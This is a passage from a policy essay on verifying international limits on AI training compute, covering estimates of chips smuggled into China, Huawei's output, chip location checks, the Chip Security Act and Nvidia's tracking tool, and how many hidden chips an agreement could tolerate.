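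Earlier estimates were lower but overlap with this one. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Its researchers found 132 advertisements on three Chinese online marketplaces, and the sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together.

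One alleged case resembles the invented chip balance. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Most of the other 50,000 seem to have been newer models, so Epoch AI counts them as equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 26 days. The gap gives investigators a good reason to ask where the chips are, but it does not show that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows that none did.

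Chips smuggled into China to evade American export controls would not necessarily stay hidden from a future verifier, because the Chinese government could declare them under an agreement. But the United States could not tell whether the declaration was complete. If China declared 400,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, that might be the whole stock or a quarter of it, and either would fit Epoch AI's range of estimates. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing power without more information, for example from a requirement that suppliers identify their customers.

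Legal sales add to the chips already outside any inventory. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that a January 2026 US rule could allow exports of up to one million chips to China. Export licences at least create a record of the first buyer. A verifier could start from these records and ask each buyer to show the chips or explain where they went.

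China also makes its own chips, which do not appear in American supply chain records. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with about 6.89 million for the United States. The low and high estimates for Huawei differ by the equivalent of 98,000 B300s, each much faster than an H100. A state that hid that many could break the limit in well under a month. An agreement would therefore need inspectors in Chinese factories as well as records from American companies.

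Older chips are slower but still useful. About 32,000 A100s, an older Nvidia model, can do the work of 10,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's conversion. Wasil and colleagues suggest adding verification equipment to older chips or phasing them out. Scher and Thiergart propose tax incentives for universities and small companies to move their chips into large data centres, where inspectors could count them. An amnesty for unregistered chips would probably help too, since owners who smuggled chips have little reason to come forward if they will be punished.

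Military data centres pose a harder political problem. If an agreement exempted them, a state could train any model there. If it included them, inspectors would have to approach computers that run classified networks. Governments might accept declaring the locations, as they did for missile bases. They could also let inspectors count chips at the gate without entering the server rooms, but inspectors would still have to trust the state about chips that arrived before the counting began. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities.

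### Asking a chip where it is

A location check could tell the verifier roughly where a chip is without a visit. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, as in attestation, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a chip in southern Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within two thousandths of a second, it is at most 300 kilometres away and can't be in China. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

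This check fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key, because another computer near the server can then respond in the chip's place. H100s have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand an attack by a capable government. They expected that new chips with better protection would take at least two years. Adding a separate security processor and a tamper-proof case to existing chips might be faster, but somebody would first have to find those chips. A chip that is switched off or disconnected also doesn't respond, so the agreement would have to say how long a chip may go without responding before inspectors come to look for it.

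Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling by requiring location checks for advanced chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. In November, the Senate was considering whether to include the bill in its annual defence legislation.

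Nvidia has since announced some checks of its own. On 30 November 2026, it said that some foreign cloud companies must use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying chips' identity and location, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that the results will be available for US Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also plans to visit customers after delivery. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not said what will happen to customers who don't comply.

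The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A verifier would need a similar tool for every major maker's chips, both in the United States and abroad.

China has already objected to location tracking for chips. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained security risks, citing American calls for such tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Beijing's suspicion is understandable, since a tool that an American company runs for American auditors could show a rival where China's computing power is. The two governments might accept location checks that applied equally to both and that both could examine, but the current American measures are not designed for that.

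### How many missing chips an agreement can tolerate

Baker concluded in 2023 that governments could reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying large-scale AI training to ones they had already managed in nuclear arms control. They would first need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a limited verification system that they could expand later. Nuclear safeguards expanded in this way, from research reactors to all declared facilities and, after Iraq, to the search for undeclared ones.

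The sceptical case draws largely on facts that Scher and Thiergart report, although they think verification is probably feasible with enough political will. Small clusters are easy to hide, and many chips left the factory without anyone tracking them. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs, by about two thirds a year according to an estimate Scher and Thiergart cite.

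The two sides disagree about whether a dangerous training run needs more chips than a state could hide. Baker's cost estimates assume that a violation needs at least 10,000 chips for a year, and his scheme tracks chips from the factory onwards. Counting and inspecting would work much as they do for nuclear material if a state could hide only a few hundred chips, but even perfect inspections of declared data centres would not be enough if it could hide 50,000.

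For a fixed limit of 10^26 FLOP, the current evidence favours the sceptics. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips spans a range of 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than 100 times the number that could exceed the limit in 290 days. Most of the smuggled chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres that China would have no reason to hide, but a verifier could not confirm this from the public record.

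The answer is more favourable if the agreement only has to prevent a secret project from overtaking everyone else. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could enforce a fixed computing limit indefinitely. They would use verification to oversee the most advanced models, so that governments have time to prepare before others can match them. For that purpose, the share of the world's chips that is hidden matters more than the number hidden. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and if the stock triples, the same number of chips will be about 1 percent.

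The share of AI computing power that is unaccounted for falls only if makers and sellers start accounting for new chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a register that began now would soon cover most of the world's AI computing power, even if inspectors never found the older chips. If governments wait until they have negotiated a limit, far more chips will be unaccounted for.
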